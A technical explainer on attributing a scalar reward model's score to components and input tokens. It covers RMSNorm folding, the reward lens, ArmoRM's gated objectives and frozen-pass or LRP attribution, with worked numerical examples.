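# Attributing a Reward Model's Score: From Input Tokens to the Scalar Output

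## What does a reward model compute, and what does it mean to attribute its score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences to train a reward model, and adjusting the language model so that its responses score well. Errors in the reward model can therefore end up in the language model.

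Attributing a score means dividing it among the parts of the network that produced it, or among the words of the input. Most tools for this come from work on models that generate text. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) introduces a software library of the same name and points out that these tools must be rederived for reward models, because they all end in a projection onto a vocabulary and a reward model has no such projection.

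An attribution explains why a particular reward model gave a response its score, not whether the response deserved it. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained reward models from the same starting network on different preference data. In one of their examples, the model trained for harmlessness scores a refusal above an informative answer because, according to them, it treats a request about an email as a privacy violation. The model trained for helpfulness scores the informative answer higher.

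### From text to one number

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 is an openly available reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1. It has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and one output. Suppose it receives the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and the response "Canberra." A chat template joins the two texts and adds markers for the start and end of each turn. A tokenizer then splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary.

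An embedding table supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. These vectors are the starting values of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block:

    h ← h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))
    h ← h + MLP(RMSNorm(h))

RMSNorm (root-mean-square normalisation) divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Each block takes this rescaled copy as input and adds its output to the unscaled stream. Because blocks change the stream only by adding to it, the final vector at any position is the embedding plus the outputs of 64 attention and MLP blocks. Each of these 65 terms comes from a single component.

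Attention moves information between positions. Each attention block here has 32 heads. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to one over that position and all earlier ones, then takes the weighted average of vectors from those positions. An output matrix turns the results of all the heads into one vector of width 4,096. Later positions get no weight, so information only flows forward through the text.

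An MLP block works on one position at a time. In Llama it has a gate:

    MLP(x) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x) )

The matrices W_gate and W_up each expand the vector to 14,336 numbers, SiLU is a smooth function that maps large negative inputs to nearly zero, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and W_down brings the result back to 4,096 numbers. The attention weights, the gates and the divisors in RMSNorm make the whole computation nonlinear. If we hold all three at their values for a given input, the rest is linear, and several attribution methods depend on that.

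A language model would now multiply the last vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry, to score candidates for the next token. The reward model has a single row instead:

    r(x, y) = w_r · RMSNorm(h_last) + b_r

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and h_last is the residual stream at the last token after layer 32. The reward direction w_r is a vector of 4,096 learned weights. The bias b_r is a constant that the standard Llama version of this head leaves out.

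Lambert gives this as the default design. The code in the book finds the last token that is not padding, usually an end marker, and passes its vector to the head. Only that position can receive information from every other token, and the final vectors at all the other positions go unused. The word "Canberra" can therefore affect the score only through what attention carries from its position to the last one, directly or by way of positions in between. (Outcome and process reward models differ here: they make a prediction at every token, or at the end of every reasoning step.)

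### What training fixes and what it leaves open

The training data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, gives each item a positive strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths. If the strengths are exponentials of the scores, then

    P(y₁ beats y₂) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂),   with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

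Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human choice. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

    loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

If the preferred response scores 6.0 and the other scores 4.0, the predicted probability of that preference is σ(2.0) = 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If people had preferred the response that scored 4.0, the probability would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. The size of the training update is proportional to one minus the probability. This factor grows as the order gets worse, from 0.12 for the correct order to 0.5 for a tie and 0.88 for the wrong order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the updates as largest for pairs with similar scores.

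Only the gap enters the loss. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to every score:

    [r(x, y⁺) + c(x)] − [r(x, y⁻) + c(x)] = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) make this argument in *Poolwise* and conclude that shifting every score for a prompt by the same amount leaves the loss, the accuracy on pairs and every ranking within that prompt unchanged. The shift can differ from prompt to prompt. A model that gives 106.0 and 104.0, or 1.0 and −1.0, fits the example pair exactly as well as one that gives 6.0 and 4.0.

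This freedom to shift each prompt's scores separately depends on the data as well as the formula. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both responses in a pair to answer the same prompt. With enough comparisons across prompts, the scores could shift only by one constant shared by all of them. Training on numerical ratings also prevents prompt-specific shifts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show, because a regression loss penalises any shift away from the prompt's average rating.

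The level of a score can carry useful information. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six open reward models, including the Skywork model above, to select the top 30 percent of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the model's mean score on twelve other responses to the same prompt, which leaves the rankings within a prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and by 0.26 for the Skywork model, which had trained only on pairs. The loss did not require the level to carry this information, but it presumably did because the same weights serve all prompts.

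The level is not a clean measure of quality either. On HelpSteer2, a related dataset where average human ratings hardly vary between prompts, differences between prompts still accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores.

### Why attribution often uses a pair

Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response 6.0 and the rejected response 4.0, and one MLP block adds 3.0 to each score. The block seems to account for half of the preferred response's score, but it accounts for none of the 2.0-point difference between the two. It may be supplying part of c(x), the amount that training left unconstrained. Subtracting one response's contributions from the other's removes c(x) and leaves the contributions to the reward difference, which the loss did constrain.

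Attributing the score difference between a preferred and a rejected response has two drawbacks. The contributions change if a different rejected response is used, even though the preferred response stays the same. The two responses also rarely line up word for word, so the difference in their scores is easier to divide among the model's components than among tokens.

Attributing a single score is still useful when someone uses that score on its own. For example, a filter that keeps every response above a threshold depends on the score's absolute level, and an attribution can show how much of a high score any response to that prompt would have received. In reinforcement learning, however, Lambert gives the standard result that subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected policy-gradient update unchanged, so c(x) drops out as it does from the loss.

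### Three questions under one name

People who ask for an attribution of the score 6.0 may want to know how much each component added to it. Projecting each component's output onto w_r gives these amounts. All of these outputs are at the last token position, so we can't tell from a large amount for the MLP block in layer 31 which words of the response produced it.

They may instead want to know which input tokens the score came from. That requires tracing the score back through the attention blocks to earlier positions, or measuring how it changes with each token's embedding.

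Or they may want to know what would change the score, such as whether removing the response's opening compliment would lower it. To find out, they have to change something and run the model again.

A contribution is the share of the score from the original run that an attribution method assigns to a component, a token or some other part. A causal effect is the change in the score when someone replaces or removes that part and runs the model again.

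A component's contribution and its causal effect can differ in both directions. Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the score, and a later component B adds nothing but would add 2.0 if A's output were missing. A's contribution is 2.0, but its causal effect is zero. An early component whose output is orthogonal to w_r has zero contribution, but removing it could change the score a lot if later layers depend on its output. Real networks have both kinds of component, and Nadaf found that contributions did not predict causal effects in the two reward models he tested.

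Completeness, which some authors call conservation, is the property that all contributions add up to the score, or to its difference from a stated reference:

    C₁ + C₂ + … + C_n = r(x, y) − r(baseline)

Nadaf uses completeness to test the library's code by checking that the component contributions plus b_r match the model's own output to floating-point precision. It is a weak test of anything else, because a method that assigned the entire 6.0 to the final full stop would also be complete. Causal effects need not be additive. In the example with A and B, removing either one alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 2.0 points.

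The baseline is the reference input or activation against which a method measures a contribution. It can be a vector of zeros, an average over many inputs, or the matching activation from another response. The MLP block that added 3.0 to both responses' scores contributes 3.0 relative to a baseline of zeros and 0 relative to the other response, and both figures are correct.

Causal experiments need a reference too, and researchers choose it partly on practical grounds. Tanwar and Atanasova tried replacing neurons' activations with their means, but the results varied much more from model to model than with zeros, so they used zeros throughout. Nadaf warns that zeros can put a network into states unlike any that normal inputs produce. A preference pair partly avoids this problem because the second response supplies activations from a real input.

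### Scalar reward models in 2026

The model described so far is a scalar reward model. The main alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that compares responses by writing a verdict, often after some reasoning. Published comparisons of the two disagree. Lambert writes in the November 2026 version of the book that generative models tend to score lower than scalar ones on reward-model benchmarks. *RRC* (2026) finds generative models clearly better at ranking responses when both kinds are trained on the same preference data, but only marginally better when their output is used as a score in reinforcement learning.

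Size explains part of the disagreement. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that scalar models outperform generative models at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gain little more up to 70 billion, while generative models improve substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Scalar models have still improved over time. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports a benchmark average of 76.0 for the Skywork model used as the example here and 83.2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a later scalar model of about the same size.

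Some large developers have moved to generative reward models for at least part of their training. NVIDIA released the one it used for RLHF on Nemotron 3 Ultra, its 550-billion-parameter language model. According to the data company Kili Technology, DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one when training its V4 models on tasks whose results are hard to verify. When a program can check the answers, a developer may not need a learned reward model at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that relied entirely on such checks.

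A direct score still takes less compute, because it needs only one pass through the network. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a small scoring probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge in otherwise identical training runs. The probe needed 2.3 hours of judging time, compared with 25 for the generative judge, and the policy trained with the probe scored higher on a science test (0.643 vs. 0.594). A more accurate judge also doesn't always produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that on creative writing, judges that reason first were more accurate on a fixed test set, but judges that answer at once trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, and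 a third model did the grading, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

A scalar reward model's score is much easier to attribute than a generative judge's verdict. The scalar model produces one number in one pass. A generative judge reaches its verdict over many passes, each of which depends on text it has already sampled, so anyone attributing the final verdict token has to decide what to do about that text. Nadaf adds that preference data already come in contrasting pairs, and that the direction to project onto is fixed in advance as w_r, the same 4,096 weights for every prompt and response. In the Skywork model, a component's contribution to the score is therefore how far it moved the last vector along w_r. Models that combine several objectives through a prompt-dependent gate have no such fixed direction.

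## How does the score split into embedding, attention and MLP terms?

Component attribution divides a reward model's score among the embedding, the attention blocks and the MLP blocks, whose outputs add up to the final vector at the last token. Write e for the last token's embedding, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ for the vectors that the attention and MLP blocks of layer ℓ add at that position. For a model with L layers,

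    h_last = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

The sum has 2L + 1 terms, or 65 for the Skywork model. Projecting a sum onto a direction gives the same result as projecting each term and adding up, so

    w_r · h_last = w_r · e + w_r · a₁ + w_r · m₁ + … + w_r · a_L + w_r · m_L

Nadaf adds b_r to the right-hand side and calls the result an exact decomposition of the score. The idea comes from language model research, where it is called direct logit attribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) derives it with the vocabulary matrix in place of w_r. Both derivations leave out the final RMSNorm between h_last and the head.

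### Accounting for the final norm

RMSNorm multiplies by a gain and divides by a scale:

    RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / ρ(h),   with ρ(h) = √( (h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε )

Here g is the vector of learned gains, d is the width of the stream and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gains are the same for every input, so we can move them into the head. Multiplying each entry of w_r by the matching gain gives a new fixed direction, u = g ⊙ w_r. Ferrando and colleagues call this step folding.

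The scale can't move into the head, because it depends on h_last and therefore on all 65 terms together. For any one input, though, it is a number that the forward pass has already computed. Dividing every term by that number gives contributions that add up to the score:

    C_i = u · c_i / ρ(h_last)
    C₁ + C₂ + … + C_(2L+1) + b_r = r(x, y)

where c_i is the output of component i. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes the same treatment of LayerNorm, a similar norm that also subtracts the mean, and points out that it leaves the result of the computation unchanged.

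An invented model with two layers and a width of 2 shows the arithmetic. Let the embedding output be (1, 0). The first layer's attention block adds (0, 1) and its MLP block adds (2, −1). In the second layer, attention adds (−1, 2) and the MLP block adds (1, 2). The reward direction is (2, 1), both gains are 1, and ε and b_r are zero. Then

    h_last = (3, 4)
    ρ = √( (9 + 16)/2 ) = 3.54
    r = (2·3 + 1·4) / 3.54 = 2.83

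The five projections onto (2, 1) are 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4. Dividing them by 3.54 gives contributions of 0.57, 0.28, 0.85, 0 and 1.13, which add up to 2.83.

### Why removing a contributor can raise the score

The second layer's MLP block makes the largest positive contribution in this example, but removing it raises the score by 0.17. Without it, the final vector is (2, 2), the scale falls from 3.54 to 2, and the score is 6/2 = 3.0. No later component exists to compensate for the removal. The score rises because the block had been lengthening the vector, which increased the scale that the norm divides everything by.

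Rushing and Nanda derived a formula for this effect in language models, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). For a reward model without a bias it becomes

    Δr = (ρ/ρ′ − 1) · r + (ρ/ρ′) · ΔC

where ρ′ is the scale after the removal and ΔC is the change in the component's contribution at the old scale. The first part is the rescaling of the whole existing score, and the second is the loss of the component itself. In the example they come to +2.17 and −2.00.

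Rushing and Nanda measured the scale after removing one attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They picked this head because it shows the effect well, and looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its contribution was largest. The scale fell on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75 percent when they replaced it with its average output, and on 90.66 percent when they replaced it with its output from unrelated text. They attribute this to components tending to point in similar directions, so that removing one usually shortens the sum. For another head in that layer, zeroing the output sometimes raised the score of the correct token even though the head's contribution was positive. They note that RMSNorm behaves the same way.

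The rescaling part is proportional to the score. A given fall in the scale therefore moves a score of 6.0 three times as far as a score of 2.0, and makes a negative score more negative. Training on pairs does not fix the level of the scores for each prompt, so the size of this part for a single response is somewhat arbitrary.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured how far off contributions are for GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. On 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, they compared each attention head's contribution to the correct token's score with the change in that score when they subtracted the head's output just before the final norm. The average gap was 49 percent of the average size of the change. They also fine-tuned a version of the model in which a constant replaced each norm's scale, and there the gap was zero. The subtraction does not change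 later layers' outputs, so these errors come from the final norm alone.

A component can affect the score through the scale alone. In the example, the second attention block's output is orthogonal to the reward direction, so it contributes nothing, but removing it raises the score to 3.16. Some neurons in GPT-2 Medium's last MLP block seem to work this way. They affect the scores of all tokens about equally and adjust how confident the prediction is. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing the activations of three of these neurons with their averages made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect on the version without norms. In a reward model, such a neuron would get a contribution near zero even if it shrank the score a lot.

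### Why the raw gradient gives a total of zero

Many attribution methods multiply an activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. For h_last, these products don't add up to the score. Doubling h_last also doubles ρ, so the score stays the same (ignoring ε), and the gradient has no component along h_last. In the example, the gradient is (0.23, −0.17), and its dot product with (3, 4) is zero up to rounding.

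Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved the general result for LayerNorm in *XAI for Transformers*. The step back through the norm keeps a fraction ε / (ε + Var) of the total, where Var is the variance of the vector's entries. For RMSNorm, the mean square replaces the variance. In the example the mean square is 12.5, so an ε of 0.00001 would leave less than a millionth of the total.

They fix this by treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient, which takes one call to `detach()` in PyTorch. The gradient is then u/ρ, and multiplying it by a component's output gives exactly C_i. Component attribution is therefore gradient times activation with the final norm's scale held fixed.

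The two versions give quite different results for the example. The last column shows how much the score falls when a component's output is subtracted from the final sum. A negative number means the score rises.

| Component | Output | Contribution (scale fixed) | Raw gradient × output | Fall in score if subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Attention, layer 1 | (0, 1) | 0.28 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
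| MLP, layer 1 | (2, −1) | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Attention, layer 2 | (−1, 2) | 0 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
| MLP, layer 2 | (1, 2) | 1.13 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 2.83 | 0 | |

The raw gradient has the right sign for all five subtractions because it includes each component's effect on the scale. The contributions add up to the score but have the right sign for only two, so they are a worse guide here to what subtracting a component would do. Raw gradients are not reliable in general, though, since they describe only small changes. Baroni and colleagues used them to estimate the effect of swapping GPT-2 Small's residual stream between two prompts, and expected better estimates once the norms were removed. The estimates did not improve, which suggests that other nonlinearities in the network matter too.

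### The completeness check in reward-lens

Nadaf writes that reward-lens treats the final norm as absorbed into w_r. According to the appendix on the model wrapper, the library takes w_r directly from the head's weights and projects activations onto it without the norm, while the forward pass that produces the actual score keeps the norm. The completeness check compares the summed contributions with that score, yet in the appendix on component attribution Nadaf calls it the library's cleanest test of correctness.

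For a model with a final RMSNorm, these statements conflict. The unnormalised projections in the example add up to 10, but the model's score is 2.83. The check could pass only if the scale and the gains happened to cancel, or if the code rescales the cached outputs before projecting them. Users can test this by comparing the sum of the projections with the score for one response. If they differ, multiplying w_r by the gains and dividing every term by the observed scale makes the terms add up to the score.

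Within a single response, leaving out the scale does little harm because it inflates every contribution by the same factor, but leaving out the gains can change the contributions' order. If the gains in the example were 0.5 and 2 instead of 1 and 1, the folded direction would be (1, 2). The first layer's MLP block would then contribute nothing, despite its unnormalised projection of 3, while the second attention block, with a projection of 0, would contribute 0.85.

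Leaving out the scale can reverse the ranking of a preference pair. Suppose a second response has the same first four outputs as the first, but its last MLP block adds nothing. Its final vector is (2, 2), its projection is 6 and its score is 3.0. The first response's projection is 4 points higher, but its score is 0.17 lower.

Even correct contributions need some care here. The second response's are 1.00, 0.50, 1.50, 0 and 0. Subtracting them from the first response's gives

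    −0.43 − 0.22 − 0.65 + 0 + 1.13 = −0.17

The embedding and the first layer did exactly the same thing in both responses, but they still receive negative shares because the two scales differ. An alternative is to give the scale its own entry:

    r₁ − r₂ = u · (h₁ − h₂)/ρ₁ + u · h₂ · (1/ρ₁ − 1/ρ₂)
            = 1.13 − 1.30 = −0.17

Now only the last MLP block and the scale have nonzero entries. These values depend on an arbitrary choice, since using ρ₂ in the first term would give 2.00 and −2.17 instead. In real reward models, comparing the two responses' embedding terms is a quick way to spot the problem. Both responses usually end in the same marker, so any difference between these terms must come from the scale.

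### Heads, source positions and neurons

An attention block's output is itself a sum over heads, and each head's output is a sum over the positions it draws from. Let A_j be the weight that a head at the last position gives to position j, and let W_V and W_O be the matrices that the head applies to what it takes from there. Ferrando and colleagues combine the two matrices into one. With the norms included, the part of the score that this head brings from position j is

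    C(head, j) = A_j · u · ( W_O W_V RMSNorm(h_j) ) / ρ(h_last)

Here h_j is the stream at position j on entry to the layer. Summing the terms over all positions and heads gives the block's contribution. The Skywork model has 1,024 heads across all its layers, so a text of 500 tokens produces 512,000 terms.

Splitting an attention block's term by head can reveal contributions that cancel in the block's total. The second attention block in the example contributes zero to the score, but its output (−1, 2) could be the sum of (1, 1) from one head and (−2, 1) from another, which would contribute +0.85 and −0.85.

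Attention weights alone are a poor substitute for these terms. Suppose the first attention block has one head. It gives 80 percent of its weight to a position whose vector becomes (−0.5, 1) after the two matrices are applied, and 20 percent to one whose vector becomes (2, 1). The weighted average is (0, 1), as required. The first vector is orthogonal to the reward direction, so the position with 20 percent of the weight supplies the block's entire contribution of 0.28.

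Attention heads often give high weight to the first token of a text. In the GPT-2 model that Baroni and colleagues examined, this token received at least 30 percent of the attention in 55 percent of heads. When a chat template opens every text with the same marker, the vector at that position is always the same, because there are no earlier tokens to influence it. A head's contribution from that position can then vary only through the attention weight and the final scale. At later positions the vector already mixes information from several tokens, so the term for position j doesn't isolate the contribution of the word at that position.

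MLP blocks split by neuron. A Llama neuron has an activation n, which is the product of its gate and its up-projection, and a column w_out of W_down, which it adds to the stream n times over:

    C(neuron) = n · (u · w_out) / ρ(h_last)

u · w_out depends only on the weights, so it needs to be computed only once for all inputs. Its sign alone doesn't determine whether the neuron raises or lowers the score, because the up-projection can make n positive or negative. With 14,336 neurons per block, the Skywork model has 458,752 of these terms.

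According to Nadaf's package page, component attribution covers each attention head, but the paper's results have one entry for each whole attention block. For language models, the TransformerLens documentation for *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* lists functions that split the residual stream by component and by MLP neuron.

### The reward lens

The reward lens is the running total of the component terms. Nadaf defines it as the projection of the last token's residual stream after each layer:

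    RewardLens(ℓ) = w_r · h^(ℓ) + b_r

From one layer to the next, the lens value changes by that layer's attention term plus its MLP term, so the lens shows the same quantities as component attribution, in the order the network adds them. For a preference pair, the library computes the lens for both responses and subtracts one from the other. It then reports a "crystallisation depth", the first layer at which the difference has the same sign as its final value and at least half its magnitude.

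As with the component terms, the library leaves out the norm, which can be applied in two ways. Dividing each layer's vector by the final scale gives a running total of the true contributions, which ends at the score. Dividing it by its own scale instead gives the score the model would return if the head were attached at that point. TransformerLens recommends the second method for language models.

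| Stream in the example | Projection without the norm | Divided by final scale | Divided by its own scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the embedding, (1, 0) | 2 | 0.57 | 2.83 |
| After layer 1, (3, 0) | 6 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| After layer 2, (3, 4) | 10 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

In the first two versions, the score builds up gradually and passes half its final value in layer 1. In the last version, it is at its final value from the start, because the three vectors, divided by their own scales, have equal projections onto (2, 1). The embedding alone still didn't determine the score, since the later layers could have turned the vector in a direction that scores lower. The head was also trained only on final-layer vectors, so its output on earlier ones may not mean much. For language models, some researchers address this by training a separate linear map for each layer, a method called the tuned lens.

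Nadaf acknowledges that leaving out the norm puts the intermediate values on a different scale from the final one, but reports that the crystallisation depths hardly depend on where the norm is applied. The example suggests that they could depend on it in other models. The halfway rule compares an intermediate value with the final one, so it makes sense only if both come from the same kind of projection.

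### A head with 19 objectives and a gate

The other model that Nadaf tested, ArmoRM, has no single reward direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built it so that people could see which qualities a score reflects. They froze an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had been trained on pairs, and fitted a linear layer with 19 rows to predict ratings for 19 objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. With W_k for the row of objective k, the objective scores are

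    s_k = W_k · RMSNorm(h_last)

A small network called the gate decides how much each objective counts. It reads the vector at the last token of the prompt and returns 19 weights q_k(x), which are never negative and add up to one. Most of the objective scores rise with verbosity, so Wang and colleagues first subtract a multiple λ_k of the verbosity score from each. They chose the multiples so that the adjusted scores have no rank correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. The final score is

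    r(x, y) = Σ_k q_k(x) · ( s_k − λ_k · s_verbosity ) = Σ_k α_k(x) · s_k

α_k is the gate's weight q_k for every objective except verbosity. Verbosity's coefficient is q_verbosity − Σ_k λ_k · q_k, which can be negative.

For a given prompt the coefficients are fixed numbers, so the 19 rows combine into one direction:

    w(x) = Σ_k α_k(x) · W_k

Using w(x) in place of w_r makes the split into components exact again. Both responses in a preference pair share this direction because the gate's output depends only on the prompt. Each component's contribution also splits by objective. RLHFlow's configuration file for the model lists 32 layers, so the full table has 65 components × 19 objectives = 1,235 entries.

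By default, reward-lens uses the plain average of the 19 rows instead. Nadaf considers this the right approximation for analyses that aggregate over objectives, and argues that no single direction could represent a gate that changes with the prompt. That is true across prompts, but w(x) is the exact direction for any one prompt. Users can compute it from the 19-row matrix, which the library also provides, and the coefficients the model supplies.

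For a prompt asking for synonyms of "beautiful", RLHFlow's model card, *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1*, lists the largest coefficients as 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for instruction following. Code complexity is an odd objective to come first for this prompt, so the labels may be inaccurate. The average gives all 19 objectives the same coefficient of 1/19, or 0.053, so it understates code complexity almost fourfold and gives verbosity the wrong sign. The card's sample response has a verbosity score of about 0.36, which lowers the model's score by 0.039 but would appear to add 0.019 under the average.

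Even with the norm handled correctly, contributions along the average direction add up to the mean of the 19 objective scores rather than to ArmoRM's score. That mean ignores the gate and the verbosity correction. Contributions along w(x) do add up to the score. In RLHFlow's example code, the weighted objective scores equal the model's output to within 0.001.

Even w(x) doesn't explain the gate's outputs. A component that changes the vector at the end of the prompt can change all 19 coefficients, and therefore the score, but its contribution at the last token doesn't include that effect. Explaining why ArmoRM gave code complexity so much weight for a question about synonyms would require attributing the gate's outputs separately, starting from the prompt's last token.

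## How is the score traced back through the layers to the input tokens?

Splitting the score by component doesn't show which input tokens produced a late block's contribution, because the block's input already mixes information from many tokens. To find them, an attribution method has to divide the contribution among the block's inputs, then divide those shares among the inputs of earlier blocks, and so on down to the embeddings.

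ALTI-Logit, a method for language models, traces the output only partly back to the input tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how it follows attention back to earlier positions but does not divide each MLP block's contribution among the tokens. It therefore gives one share per token plus one share per MLP block. If late MLP blocks supply much of a reward model's score, that part is not attributed to any token.

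### From the head back to the embeddings

A frozen pass reruns the network with the attention weights, norm scales and MLP gates fixed at their values for this input. The score stays the same and the rest of the computation becomes linear, which makes it simple to trace the score back through all the layers to the input tokens.

The trace works backwards with a vector of coefficients g at each token position. The product g · h is the part of the score that comes through the residual stream h at that position. At the top of the network only the last position has nonzero coefficients, which are the folded reward direction divided by the final norm's scale:

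    g_last = u / ρ(h_last)

Next comes the last layer's MLP block. Write N for its norm with the scale held, which is just a multiplication of each entry by a fixed number, and s for the observed gate values SiLU(W_gate · N h). The block is then a single matrix M, and the coefficients below it are

    M = W_down · diag(s) · W_up · N
    g (below the block) = g + Mᵀ g

where diag(s) is the matrix with s on its diagonal. The first g on the right is there because the stream also passes around the block unchanged.

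An attention block spreads the coefficients to earlier positions. If A_tj is the weight that a head at position t gives to position j, then

    g_j (below the block) = g_j + Σ_heads Σ_t A_tj · (W_O W_V N_j)ᵀ g_t

Below the last attention block, earlier positions have coefficients too, so from layer 31 down the trace also runs through the MLP blocks at those positions. At the bottom, each token's contribution is the product of its coefficients and its embedding e_i:

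    C_i = g_i · e_i
    C_1 + C_2 + … + C_n + b_r = r(x, y)

The sum is exact if the layers have no bias terms, because a chain of linear steps without constants is itself linear.

In an example one-layer model of width 1 without norms, the word "Canberra" has the embedding 2 and the end marker has the embedding 1. At the last position, one attention head gives "Canberra" a weight of 0.75 and the marker 0.25, then doubles the weighted sum. It adds 2 × (1.5 + 0.25) = 3.5, which raises the residual stream from 1 to 4.5. The MLP block has an up-projection and a down-projection of 1 and a gate value of 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8. With a reward direction of 1, the score is 4.5 + 1.8 = 6.3.

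The embedding contributes 1.0 to the score, attention 3.5 and the MLP block 1.8. The backward coefficient starts at 1 at the top and becomes 1.4 below the MLP block. "Canberra" therefore contributes 1.4 × 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 4.2, and the marker contributes 1.4 × (1 + 2 × 0.25) × 1 = 2.1. These totals include the MLP block's 1.8, of which 1.2 goes to "Canberra" and 0.6 to the marker. ALTI-Logit would assign only 3.0 to "Canberra" and 1.5 to the marker, and would attribute the remaining 1.8 to the MLP block.

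Special tokens have embeddings like any other token, so they also receive contributions. These can be large, as with the end marker's third of the score in the example. In heatmaps for Llama 3.2 1B, Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit gave high importance to the marker that opens the text. Anyone who plots only the words of a response should therefore also report the total for the template's markers.

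### How exact the frozen pass is

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden tested the idea on whole language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The frozen pass gives one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing the results reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision. The same calculation with ordinary gradients, which let the attention weights, norms and gates vary, gave a result far from the true output.

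For Llama 3.2 3B, each of these matrices is 3,072 by 3,072, and computing the full set for eight tokens took about 10 seconds. A reward model needs much less computation because it has a single output. Each matrix shrinks to one row, the coefficients g_i, and one backward pass through the frozen network gives all the rows.

The linear map is valid only for the input it came from. Golden stresses that it fails even for slightly different embeddings, because the attention weights, gates and scales would change. So although the map attributes 4.2 points to "Canberra", removing the word would not necessarily lower the score by that much.

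The token contributions sum exactly to the score, except for the part that comes from bias terms. A bias adds the same vector whatever the tokens are, so its share of the score can't be attributed to any token. The Llama-based Skywork model has no biases in its attention and MLP blocks, but GPT-2 and BERT do. If a model adds a bias b_V to its value vectors, each head adds W_O b_V at every position wherever it attends, because the attention weights sum to one.

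In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) treat a bias as an extra input that always equals one and assign it its own share of the score. They also mention spreading that share evenly over the real inputs, which makes the token contributions add up to the score but credits tokens with a part they didn't cause. Listing the biases' share separately seems cleaner. To check the code, Arras and colleagues suggest setting all the biases to zero, after which the token contributions should add up to the model's output.

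### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The frozen pass is a special case of an older family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first developed for image classifiers. Instead of coefficients, LRP passes amounts of the output itself, called relevance, from each layer to the one before. Its conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

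    Σ_i R_i (layer ℓ−1) = Σ_j R_j (layer ℓ) = … = r(x, y)

For a linear layer with outputs z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij, the standard rule divides each output's relevance in proportion to what each input added:

    R_i = Σ_j ( x_i w_ij / z_j ) · R_j

If one input adds 12 to an output and another adds −2, the output is 10, and the inputs receive 120 percent and −20 percent of its relevance. When the output z_j is close to zero, these fractions become very large, so most implementations add a small stabilising constant ε to the denominator. The constant absorbs a little of the relevance.

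This rule and the coefficients above give the same result. Suppose the relevance of each output is its value times its coefficient, R_j = z_j g_j. Then z_j cancels in the rule, leaving R_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ij g_j, which is the input's value times its own coefficient. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for every type of layer in a transformer. An implementation can therefore use an ordinary backward pass with some quantities detached, and needs no division or stabilising constant.

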